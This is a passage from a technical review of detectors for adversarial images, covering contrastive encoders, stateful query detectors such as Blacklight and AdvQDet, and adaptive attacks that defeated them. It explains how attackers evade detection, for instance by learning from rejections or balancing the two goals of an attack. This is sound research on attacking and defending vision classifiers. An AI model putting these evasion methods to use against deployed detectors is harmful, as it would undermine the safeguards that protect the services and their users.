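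| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | TI-FGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TI-FGSM | 98.45% | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

FGSM and PGD are similar attacks, and a detector trained on either one works almost perfectly on the other. The largest drop is from FGSM to TIPIM, where accuracy was 94.47%. The FGSM-trained detector made so few mistakes on the FGSM test that it can have flagged at most about 0.7% of clean images, so it must have missed about 6% of TIPIM images. A detector that flagged every image would have had an accuracy of about 93%, because the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that only about 7% of the test images were clean. With a budget of 10/255, the FGSM-trained detector's accuracy was 99.67%, so the larger perturbations were easier to recognise.

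Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, made the test harder by using ten older attacks for training and seven newer ones for testing, all with a budget of only 2/255. They think detectors generalise poorly because images from one attack occupy only a small part of the space that attacked images in general can occupy. Their method tries to cover more of that space:

1. Train an encoder with a contrastive loss in which attacked images match if the same attack produced them.
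2. Group attacks whose embeddings have similar distributions.
3. Choose one attack from each group so that the chosen attacks together cover as much of the space as possible.
4. Train a detector on clean images and the chosen attacks, while aligning its features with those from a mixture of all ten attacks.

They avoid the usual crops and other alterations in the first step because these could weaken the perturbation the encoder is supposed to recognise. The detector in the last step also uses filters that bring out fine detail.

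The next table shows the share of correct decisions on CIFAR-10 images attacked through a ResNet-18. SSA, the hardest attack on average, alters the image's frequencies while it computes the gradient. SA is an earlier detector that applies a method from text analysis to the classifier's hidden layers.

| Detector | Training attacks | Average over seven new attacks | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | One | 84.4% | 59.8% |
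| LID | The chosen set | 76.7% | 57.3% |
| SA | One | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| SA | The chosen set | 92.7% | 88.9% |
| AED-PADA | The chosen set | 94.7% | 84.3% |

Training on more varied attacks helped SA but made LID worse, so variety alone does not ensure that a detector generalises. AED-PADA's advantage also depended on the classifier under attack. When a VGG-16 replaced the ResNet-18, AED-PADA's average fell to 88.3% and its result on SSA fell to 65.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

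### Known attacks or clean images

A detector that learns the marks of known attacks can use small, specific clues and ignore most harmless variation, which helps keep false alarms low. However, it can miss attacks that leave different marks. A model of clean images does not depend on a list of attacks, but it has no examples from which to learn which deviations are harmless.

The results fit this account, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. ForensicsSAM's detector flagged about 0.2% of clean images and caught nearly every attack similar to those it was trained on. Li and colleagues' encoder, which was trained without attacked images, flagged 5% to 8% of clean images and missed more than 10% of attacked ones.

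Training on attacks can also make a detector depend on the type of photograph it was trained on. Li and colleagues compared their encoder with DTBA, a supervised detector that learned from labelled clean and attacked images. They trained both models on ImageNet photographs, then tested them on CIFAR-100 as well as ImageNet.

| Detector | Attacked ImageNet images flagged | Attacked CIFAR-100 images flagged | Clean ImageNet images flagged | Clean CIFAR-100 images flagged |
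|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 90.3% | 78.2% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Li and colleagues' encoder | 90.5% | 87.0% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

On familiar photographs, the encoder and DTBA were almost equally good at catching attacks, but on new ones DTBA's false positive rate more than tripled and the encoder's doubled. A detector may also need attacked images only to choose its settings. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that one of CADet's rival methods did much worse when it was calibrated without attacked images.

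### Training an encoder to ignore attacks

Contrastive training for robustness pulls attacked images towards clean ones, whereas a detector needs them kept apart. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* uses an attacked image as the anchor, a clean image of its true class as the positive and a clean image of another class as the negative. *C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) matches each clean image with its own PGD and Carlini-Wagner versions, then trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder.

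For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, this training raised accuracy under PGD from 15.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy under FGSM, which the training did not include, rose from 18.5% to 55.3%. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so the higher accuracy under PGD after training suggests that the PGD test may have been too weak to show how robust the network is.

If an encoder f is perfectly invariant, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every allowed perturbation δ, its embedding can't be used to detect attacks. Any score computed from f is the same for a clean image and its attacked version, so the AUROC over such pairs is exactly 0.5. But a classifier that uses the same embedding would also give both images the same label, so the attack would fail.

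The conflict matters when invariance is incomplete, as it usually is, or when the encoder is used to protect a different classifier that the attack still fools. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares several versions of CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder on attacked images. With an attack budget of 4/255, the best version classified 15.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.1% to 71.5%. Most attacks still succeeded, so a detector would have been useful.

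Some evidence suggests that such training weakens the signal. Adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP's embeddings drift so much less under noise that Xing and colleagues computed their drift score with the original encoder.

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argues the opposite, that a robust model forces an attacker to make larger changes, which are easier to detect. Its experiments used LASSO, a form of linear regression. Attacks on a deep network with a fixed perturbation budget are different because the attacker cannot make larger changes, so robustness has to show up as fewer successful attacks.

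Joe and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they compared training that puts attacked images in a separate cluster with training that keeps them in their original class. The network with the separate cluster was harder to fool in all ten CIFAR-10 tests, which covered targeted and untargeted attacks at five budgets. On MNIST it was harder to fool in seven of ten tests, but it did worse against both ℓ0 attacks. Teaching a network to set successful attacks apart can therefore make it more robust than training for invariance alone.

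But these results do not show that invariance harms detection. An ordinary classifier, trained for neither purpose, failed on every CIFAR-10 image under both ℓ∞ budgets, while the network trained only for invariance failed on 55% and 89%. At the larger budget, the invariant network had an AUROC of 0.16 and the ordinary classifier 0.47, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 0.64. The invariant network used distance as its score and the other two used the top probability, so the scoring rule may matter as much as the training. None of these studies compared how well the same scoring rule detects the same attacked images before and after training an encoder for invariance.

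ForensicsSAM avoids the conflict by using two networks. Its ResNet-18 detector learns to separate attacked images from clean ones, while extra parameters in SAM's encoder learn to bring an attacked image's features back to those of its clean version. These parameters are switched on only when the detector flags an image. With them, the F1 score for locating edited regions in attacked images rose from 0.246 to 0.660, compared with 0.753 for clean images. Because the detector works on the original pixels, correcting the features does not remove the evidence it uses.

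## Contrastive tuning to recognise the queries of one attack

An encoder that ignores perturbations can be used to tell that two images are nearly the same, though not whether a single image is perturbed. This helps against query-based attacks, which send a model many near-copies of one picture. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and looks for such copies, so it does not have to decide whether any one image is perturbed.

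### Why an attack sends near-copies

NES, a query-based attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, adds random noise δᵢ to the current image x, sends n such copies, and weights each noise pattern by the loss L that it produced:

g ≈ (1/(nσ))·Σᵢ L(x + σδᵢ)·δᵢ

The noise scale σ must be small because the estimate describes the slope at x only if the copies stay close to x. If the model returns only a label, NES must also estimate each loss from the labels of more copies. With its default settings of four noise patterns and 50 copies for each, one gradient estimate takes 200 queries.

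Other attacks also send similar queries. The Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary in small steps, and HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) repeatedly halves the distance to it. Li and colleagues, who built the Blacklight detector, found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of clean images.

A stateful detector makes use of this as follows:

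1. Turn the new query into an embedding or a hash, a short code computed from the pixels.
2. Find the most similar stored queries.
3. Flag the new query if the similarity is above a threshold.
4. Store it, and respond to an alarm by rejecting the query, banning the account or returning a misleading or old answer.

### From one account's history to a shared store

The first such detector, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a separate history for each account. It already used an encoder tuned with a contrastive loss. Matching pairs were a CIFAR-10 image and an altered copy, for example a rotated or brightened one, and non-matching pairs were two different images. If the first pair has embeddings e₁ and e₂ and the second has e₃ and e₄, the loss is

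‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

with the margin m set to √10. The detector measured the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history. The threshold would have flagged 0.1% of the training images if they had arrived as queries in random order.

After each alarm, the detector emptied the history and the service banned the account. The detector could therefore raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, and its actual rate was almost exactly that. NES needed about 325,200 queries for a successful attack and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 and set off 288. The encoder was most useful when attackers disguised each query with a strong change in brightness, scale or contrast, or with a network trained for the purpose. In these cases, it raised four to eight times as many alarms as plain pixel distance did.

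Chen and colleagues measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would use up, which was at least 82 for every attack they tried. Newer attacks need fewer queries, and so fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) completed one of these attacks with an average of two accounts and another with three.

Blacklight closes this gap by keeping one store for all users. It rounds the pixel values into bins 50 levels wide, lays them out in a row and slides a window of 20 values along it, which gives 3,053 windows for a CIFAR-10 image. It hashes each window together with a secret random number, keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order, and flags the query if more than 25 of them match the hashes of any one stored image. Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 windows, and so on average about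 0.3 of the 50 hashes.

Blacklight rejects flagged queries instead of banning accounts, and it keeps its store after an alarm. In Li and colleagues' tests, it flagged at least 95% of the queries from four of five attacks, and between 62% and 95% of those from the fifth, the Boundary Attack. The older detector flagged less than 2%, because it can raise at most one alarm in 51 queries. No attack succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its store daily, so an attacker could wait for the next clearing after every rejection, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

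PIHA, a 2023 detector by Seok-Hwan Choi and colleagues, also shares its store but uses a hash meant to reflect what people see. It blurs the image, keeps only the hue, sums it over blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. Neither hash involves training.

### How AdvQDet tunes CLIP

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) return to a trained encoder in *AdvQDet* but keep the shared store. They start with CLIP's image encoder, which splits an image into patches and turns each into a vector called a token. They add 20 tokens to this sequence and train only those, a method they call adversarial contrastive prompt tuning. They tune the encoder on ImageNet images and use the same encoder for every other dataset.

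Training has two streams. The clean stream applies SimCLR's contrastive loss to two altered views of each image. In the adversarial stream, the program perturbs both views with five steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and applies the same loss to the results. The total loss weights the two streams equally:

L = 0.5·L_clean + 0.5·L_attacked

The non-matching images are other clean views in the first loss and other attacked views in the second.

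In Wang and colleagues' equations, one loss pairs clean views with each other and the other pairs attacked views with each other. No term compares the two groups, so nothing in the equations pulls a clean image and its attacked versions together, although Wang and colleagues write that the training does this. Suppose a batch holds only a dog and a cat, and the encoder puts the clean dog at (1, 0), the clean cat at (−1, 0), the attacked dog at (−1, 0) and the attacked cat at (1, 0). Both losses are then as low as they can be, although the attacked dog has the same embedding as the clean cat.

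A real encoder is unlikely to end up like this, because a clean view and its attacked version differ only slightly and pass through the same weights. The test results also suggest that the two stay close, since AdvQDet often flags an attack at its second query, when the only stored image from that attack is usually the clean original. But this closeness comes from CLIP and the small size of the changes, and the loss does not enforce it. The pairing also differs from that of detectors trained to separate attacked images from clean ones, because an attacked image of a dog is paired only with another view of the same attacked image.

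AdvQDet flags a query if its embedding's cosine similarity to any stored embedding exceeds 0.95 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of traffic signs), or 0.90 for larger photographs. The service can then return the answer it gave to the earlier, similar query. This makes the NES gradient estimate uninformative, because if every copy gets the same answer, L is constant and g is just an average of random noise.

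### How quickly AdvQDet raises the alarm

The tests covered seven attacks on five datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet, and sets of flower and pet photographs. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 100,000 queries. On average, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. The figures were 49% and 50% for Blacklight, and 32% and 39% for PIHA.

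The table shows the ImageNet results. QEBA is a version of HSJA that draws its noise from fewer dimensions, SurFree searches in random directions without estimating a gradient, and ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time.

| Attack | Queries needed without a detector | Blacklight, detected within 3 | Blacklight, average queries to detect | AdvQDet, detected within 3 | AdvQDet, average queries to detect |
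|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 5,777 | 16% | 238.2 | 100% | 3.0 |
| HSJA | 79,622 | 0% | 8.5 | 83% | 3.9 |
| QEBA | 55,173 | 0% | 8.5 | 83% | 3.9 |
| NES | 13,277 | 100% | 3.1 | 99% | 2.5 |
| Square | 108 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| SurFree | 535 | 0% | 9.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| ZOO | 9,986 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |

Blacklight averaged 49% because it caught three of the attacks almost at once and three others only after about nine queries, which counts as a complete failure under a limit of three or five. Detection after nine queries instead of four hardly matters for an attack that needs tens of thousands. Across all the datasets, only about 1% of attacks succeeded against Blacklight, compared with none against AdvQDet and 90% with no detector. AdvQDet has a real advantage against Boundary attacks, which accounted for all the successes against Blacklight and reached a 15% success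 rate on the flower photographs.

AdvQDet's weakest results within three queries were against HSJA and QEBA, where it caught 76% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 83% on ImageNet, though it caught all of them within five. It also did slightly worse than Blacklight against NES on four datasets. On the traffic signs, it caught 95% of NES attacks within three queries and 96% within five, while Blacklight caught them all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to NES's strong noise, which distorts the embedding more than it does the hashes.

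Detection within three queries also depends on how an attack begins. Most of these attacks send the clean image first and then a noisy version of it, so an early alarm may only mean that the encoder matched those two. An attacker who already knows the model's output for the clean image could skip that first query.

### Attackers who expect a stateful detector

An attacker can try to avoid an alarm by sending queries that differ more from one another. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse this with a simple detector that rounds each of an image's d values to a whole number and flags only exact matches. Suppose the stored image lies at the centre of its rounding bins, and the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each value. The noisy copy then matches with probability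 (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For d = 3,072, this probability falls from 99.8% at β = 0.10 to about 7% at β = 0.15. The paper's theorem gives a much looser limit, because its formula uses the chance that every value changes bin, although one change is enough to prevent a match.

Real detectors tolerate some mismatches, but they face the same problem. When Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, more noise always led to either fewer detections or more false alarms. More noise also hindered the attacker, because gradients estimated from noisier copies raised the classifier's loss less. An attacker therefore wants the smallest differences that escape detection.

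Feng, Fawaz and their co-workers showed that attackers can learn from the detector's reactions, because a rejection or a ban reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method, OARS, uses these reactions to adjust the attack. For each of Blacklight and PIHA, on each of three image datasets, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Most needed fewer than 10,000 queries, and Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. Blacklight's designers had tested it against attackers who added noise, shifted and rotated the images or took larger steps, but none of these attackers learned from the rejections.

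Changing Blacklight's settings so that it also flagged less similar images raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

In AdvQDet's own tests, none of six attacks adapted with OARS succeeded against it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, while their success rates against Blacklight ranged from 37% to 100%. The tuned encoder probably explains much of the difference, because it gives similar embeddings to images that differ considerably in their pixels. But OARS uses rejections to adapt attacks, and a cached answer may look like an ordinary one to the attacker, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of returning cached answers.

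The white-box test, in which the attacker has the tuned encoder itself, was much more limited. Wang and colleagues alternated steps against the classifier with steps against the encoder. They plot similarity scores for the first 50 queries on ImageNet but report no success rates. The scores fell slightly, and at least one of the first five queries exceeded the threshold, which they counted as a detection. They add that these attacks took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. A persistent attacker could still succeed, however, if later queries get through after a detection.

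*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to make a single evasion less useful to an attacker by examining each query's whole history. The detector builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack produces a regular tree, because it sends a cluster of copies around one image, moves a step and repeats, whereas ordinary queries form loose, irregular links. A statistical filter dismisses most clean queries, and a neural network trained on graphs classifies the rest. Attacks adapted with OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, and its false positive rate was 0.04%.

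### Storing and searching the queries

A shared store has to hold a record of every query for as long as an attack might last. AdvQDet's embeddings have 512 numbers of four bytes each, or 2,048 bytes. If a million users send 100 images each, the store needs

100,000,000 × 2,048 bytes = 204.8 billion bytes

This is about 191 GiB, or 205 GB. (Wang and colleagues report 190.73 GB, but their figure is in GiB.) Blacklight's 50 hashes take up to 1,600 bytes, so it needs nearly as much space. Using two bytes per number halves the 205 GB.

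Blacklight looks up its hashes in a table, so its search time per query hardly depends on how many it has stored. AdvQDet instead compares each new embedding with every stored one, which took 8.3 milliseconds for a million embeddings on one graphics card, or 2.6 milliseconds with two-byte numbers. At the same speed, searching 100 million would take about 0.8 seconds per query, or 0.3 seconds with two-byte numbers. A large service would therefore need an approximate search, which is much faster but can miss a match. The detection results do not account for such misses.

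### False alarms from people who send similar images

Ordinary users also send near-copies. A photographer may upload ten shots of the same scene, a security camera may send a still every few seconds, and thousands of people may submit the same popular picture to a service that keeps one store of queries for all its users. An encoder trained to match crops and recoloured copies is likely to match these images too.

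Even unrelated images can cause alarms if the store is large. Suppose the similarity of two random, unrelated photographs has probability p of exceeding the threshold. With N stored images, a new one has a chance of about 1 − (1 − p)^N of matching at least one of them, if the pairs are roughly independent. For p equal to one in a billion, this is 0.1% with a million stored images but 9.5% with 100 million. The false positive rate measured on a small test set can therefore be far lower than the rate in a busy service.

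Wang and colleagues do not report a measured false positive rate. They argue that natural images differ enough for a strong encoder to tell them apart, and that a cached answer does little harm to a user whose image the detector flags by mistake. The second argument is reasonable when a user submits ten photos of the same dog, but less so for a security camera, where a person may have walked into an otherwise unchanged corridor and the cached answer is that the corridor is empty.

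Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how often Blacklight flags harmless image sequences. They made 100 sequences of 50 images for each of four categories and counted the sequences that triggered an alarm. The tuned version of Blacklight has settings chosen to give the best overall accuracy.

| Sequences flagged out of 100 | Attacks | Random images | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
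|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Tuned Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned Blacklight, ImageNet | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' detector, ImageNet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity alone could not separate the attacks from the camera sequences. Blacklight either flagged nearly every camera sequence or, with the tuned settings, missed about half of the attacks. AdvQDet was not in the comparison, but it also relies on similarity alone.

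### Looking at the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues add a second check that uses the classifier's probabilities (its soft labels). Each query in an attack depends on the classifier's earlier answers, so the probability of the original class should drift across the queries in a way that it would not across harmless near-copies.

Their detector first collects similar queries with a hash like Blacklight's. It shifts the pixel values by a secret amount and rounds some of them at random, so that an attacker cannot easily predict which copies will match. This is a response to a weakness that they found in Blacklight, where small changes scattered across the image made near-copies look unrelated. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the probability of the first query's class for each of them, in order of arrival, and applies the Ljung–Box test:

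Q = n(n + 2)·Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between answers k places apart, and the sum runs over the first few values of k. If the answers have no pattern over time, Q is usually small. The detector flags the group if a Q at least this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and only neighbouring answers compared, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the detector flags the group. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.6, which would be reached or exceeded about 20% of the time, so the detector does not flag the group.

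The method's long-run false positive rate should be slightly higher than the zeros in the table. By design, the test flags roughly 2.5% of the patternless sequences that reach it, and a true rate of up to about 1% could still produce no alarms in 300 harmless sequences. Stills from the same camera source also helped to set the thresholds. In a harder experiment, which hid 50 queries from each of 20 attacks among thousands of ordinary images and stills, the false positive rate on ImageNet averaged 6% and reached 9% for one attack. Slow changes in a real scene, such as fading daylight, could also make the answers to harmless queries drift.

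The second check also takes time. The detector needed about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack, compared with fewer than three on average for AdvQDet in its own tests. Most attacks are far from finished by then, but Square Attack needed only 17 queries on average to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in AdvQDet's tests.

The evidence on adaptive attacks is limited. Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the similarity check, using 20 images from each dataset, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same test OARS also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng, Fawaz and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two attacks. So Lee and colleagues' version of OARS was probably much weaker than the original. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the answers.

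### Attacks that need only one query

In a transfer attack, the attacker sends the finished image only once, so a stateful detector has nothing to compare it with. Chen et al. and Wang et al. both acknowledge that their detectors cannot catch such attacks. This is a serious limitation now that transfer attacks work against deployed vision-language models.

Some attacks combine the two approaches. AttackVLM prepares an image on public models such as CLIP and then improves it by querying the target, a vision-language model. AdvQDet detected this attack within three queries, but the attack needs only one query if the prepared image already works.

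Chen and colleagues suggest pairing their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images made using several other models. In their test on CIFAR-10, this training lowered the success rate of transferred FGSM images from 73.8% to 14.4%, and that of transferred Carlini-Wagner images from 59.1% to 16.4%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

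## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detectors described so far did much worse once an attacker took them into account. A few did not, but those results are harder to interpret. The detectors may be strong, or the researchers may have searched badly for images that evade them.

### What an adaptive test has to show

An adaptive attack on a clean image x succeeds only if it finds a single image x′ that meets three conditions:

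- It lies within ε of x, in the norm that the paper states.
- The classifier gives it a wrong label.
- The detector gives it a score below the threshold.

The tester has to report how many attacked images meet both of the last two conditions, because separate rates don't determine that share. If 80% of attacked images fool the classifier and 60% pass the detector, anywhere from 40% to 60% could do both. The tester also has to fix the threshold in advance, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging every image. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets the threshold to flag 5% of clean images and reports the share of attacks that go unflagged and produce a wrong label chosen beforehand.

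An attack's measured success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, because a better search might succeed on images where this attack failed.

### Why one image can meet all three conditions

An ordinary attack is designed only to produce a wrong label, so any trace it leaves is a side effect. Standard attacks usually stop either just past the decision boundary or far beyond it, and many detectors rely on one of these patterns. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that an image can be misclassified without showing either pattern. An attacker who knows the detector can look for a misclassified image whose prediction is about as confident and stable as that of a clean image.

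A linear approximation shows how much larger the perturbation has to be. Suppose the classifier's error rises fastest in one direction and the detector's score in another, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. If an ℓ2 change of size a is just enough to fool the classifier, the smallest change that fools it without raising the detector's score has size a/√(1 − c²). This is 15% larger than a for c = 0.5, 2.3 times a for c = 0.9 and seven times a for c = 0.99. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image have a cosine of around 0.02, for which the increase is negligible.

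A detector is hard to evade only if an attacker can hardly fool the classifier without raising the detector's score. BEYOND was designed to create this conflict between the attacker's two goals, but an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255 still largely defeated it. Real networks are nonlinear, so an attacker can often find a region where the conflict is weaker.

### How a search can fail

To fool a classifier alone, an attacker runs a fairly simple search for a perturbation within ε that makes the loss as large as possible. A detector adds a second goal, and researchers usually combine the two in a weighted sum. If the detector's weight is too low, the image gets a wrong label but is flagged, and if it is too high, the image passes but keeps its correct label. The right weight can differ between images and even change during one search. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation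 waste" for attacks that use up the perturbation allowed by pushing one goal far beyond what was needed while the other remains unmet. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout also failed in 2017 because of this kind of poor scaling.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker, because a gradient gives the slope at only one point, which is of little use if the function is jagged or changes in steps. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier whose designers had made it jagged by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images when they combined this with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope over a wider neighbourhood, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the jaggedness had made successful attacks harder to find but had not made the classifier harder to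 fool.

Sometimes an attack successfully optimises its objective, but the objective is wrong. One defence trains a separate detector for each class, and its designers tested it with an attack that raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. The attack can do this by raising every detector's score equally, which doesn't change the predicted label.

Details of the code can also weaken an attack. In another paper, two versions of PGD whose success rates normally differ by a few percentage points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code because of this gap and found that the attack lacked a standard step, which the designers said they had left out on purpose. Without that step, the size of each change to the image depended on the classifier's confidence and could be thousands of times too small.

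Readers can look for similar signs that an attack was run badly. More steps or a larger budget should not make a well-run attack less successful, and with a huge budget it should always succeed. One classifier of handwritten digits kept some of its accuracy under attacks with ε = 0.5, even though an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same solid grey.

### Published defences, tested again

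Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, a great improvement on the practice that Carlini and Wagner had found in their 2017 study of ten detectors. All thirteen defences nevertheless did substantially worse than their designers had reported. Three of them reject suspicious images in ways that resemble detectors described earlier:

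- *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, adds noise to an image and flags it if the class scores shift too much.
- *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues, requires an image to be stable under noise but also close enough to the boundary that a few attack steps would change its label.
- Asymmetrical adversarial training, by Yin and colleagues, is the defence with one detector per class. It can check the answer of an ordinary classifier, or the detectors can do the classifying themselves.

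The first two methods try to catch both images near the boundary and images far past it, so the successful attacks aimed for the range between. *The Odds are Odd* reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked its detector with images whose class scores resembled those of a clean image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none and the classifier was wrong every time. Hu and colleagues' detector also caught no attacks, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

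Asymmetrical adversarial training remained partly robust. With 5% of clean images flagged, robust accuracy fell from the reported 30% to 11% when the detectors checked a classifier, and from 55% to 37% when they classified the images themselves. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. They doubted that anyone could reduce its accuracy much further, since doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point. Even the 37% was below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

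A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet defeated. The Honeypot defence plants weak spots in the classifier during training and flags images that activate them. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's inner layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second classifier that receives a transformed version of the image, and SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255. The SPAM results are for ImageNet and the others for CIFAR-10.

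| Detector | Original test | Re-test, 5% of clean images flagged | Re-test, 50% of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With the detectors set to flag 5% of clean images, every attack at the more usual budget of about 8/255 succeeded against all four. The improvement came from a search that avoids perturbation waste, and the search took only a few minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. The Honeypot detector failed despite an AUROC of 0.994 against FGSM, which shows that doing well against an easy attack can prove little.

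Bryniarski and colleagues tested the idea behind the SPAM detector rather than the exact published version, because they kept the pixel statistics but replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network. The other results are firmer. For the other three detectors, they used the designers' own code or models, and the designers of two confirmed that the attacked images worked. Twelve of the thirteen groups whose defences Tramèr and colleagues tested also confirmed the findings.

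Neither study proves that the underlying ideas are worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, but that a designer needs a strong adaptive test to show it.

### Two detectors from late 2026

Current papers often include adaptive attacks, but the tests still vary in quality, even between papers by the same researchers.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) introduced a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it as a verifier. The score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the class the classifier chose. If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean images.

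The verifier is trained to recover the true labels of images made to fool both networks. These images must also produce activity inside the classifier that resembles the wrong class's "signature", the typical pattern for that class. The finished detector does not use the signatures.

In the tests, the attacker had full access to both networks and directly attacked the detector's score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far counted only images that stayed within the perturbation budget (8/255 for ℓ∞ and 3.0 for ℓ2) and that the classifier assigned a wrong label chosen in advance. The table gives the share of these images that passed the detector. The last column gives results for four older kinds of detector, based on confidence or on the classifier's features, each under a PGD attack aimed at its own score.

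| Dataset | PGD (ℓ∞) | APGD (ℓ∞) | AutoAttack, then PGD (ℓ∞) | Carlini-Wagner type (ℓ2) | Older detectors, PGD (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7–100% |

The verifier is clearly better than the older detectors, although more than half of the ℓ∞ attacks still passed it. The paper gives no results for attackers who don't know about the verifier, so we can't calculate how much that knowledge reduced detection. The closest comparison is with a version of the verifier that was not trained on adaptive attacks. In one CIFAR-10 run, 99.8% of attacked images passed that version and 53.8% passed the full one. Signatures did not help with detection. Removing them lowered the share that passed on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate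 on clean images.

The poor ℓ2 results partly reflect a larger budget. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, well below the ℓ2 budget of 3.0. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 5.2. This may be why the ℓ2 attack was the weakest of the four on that dataset.

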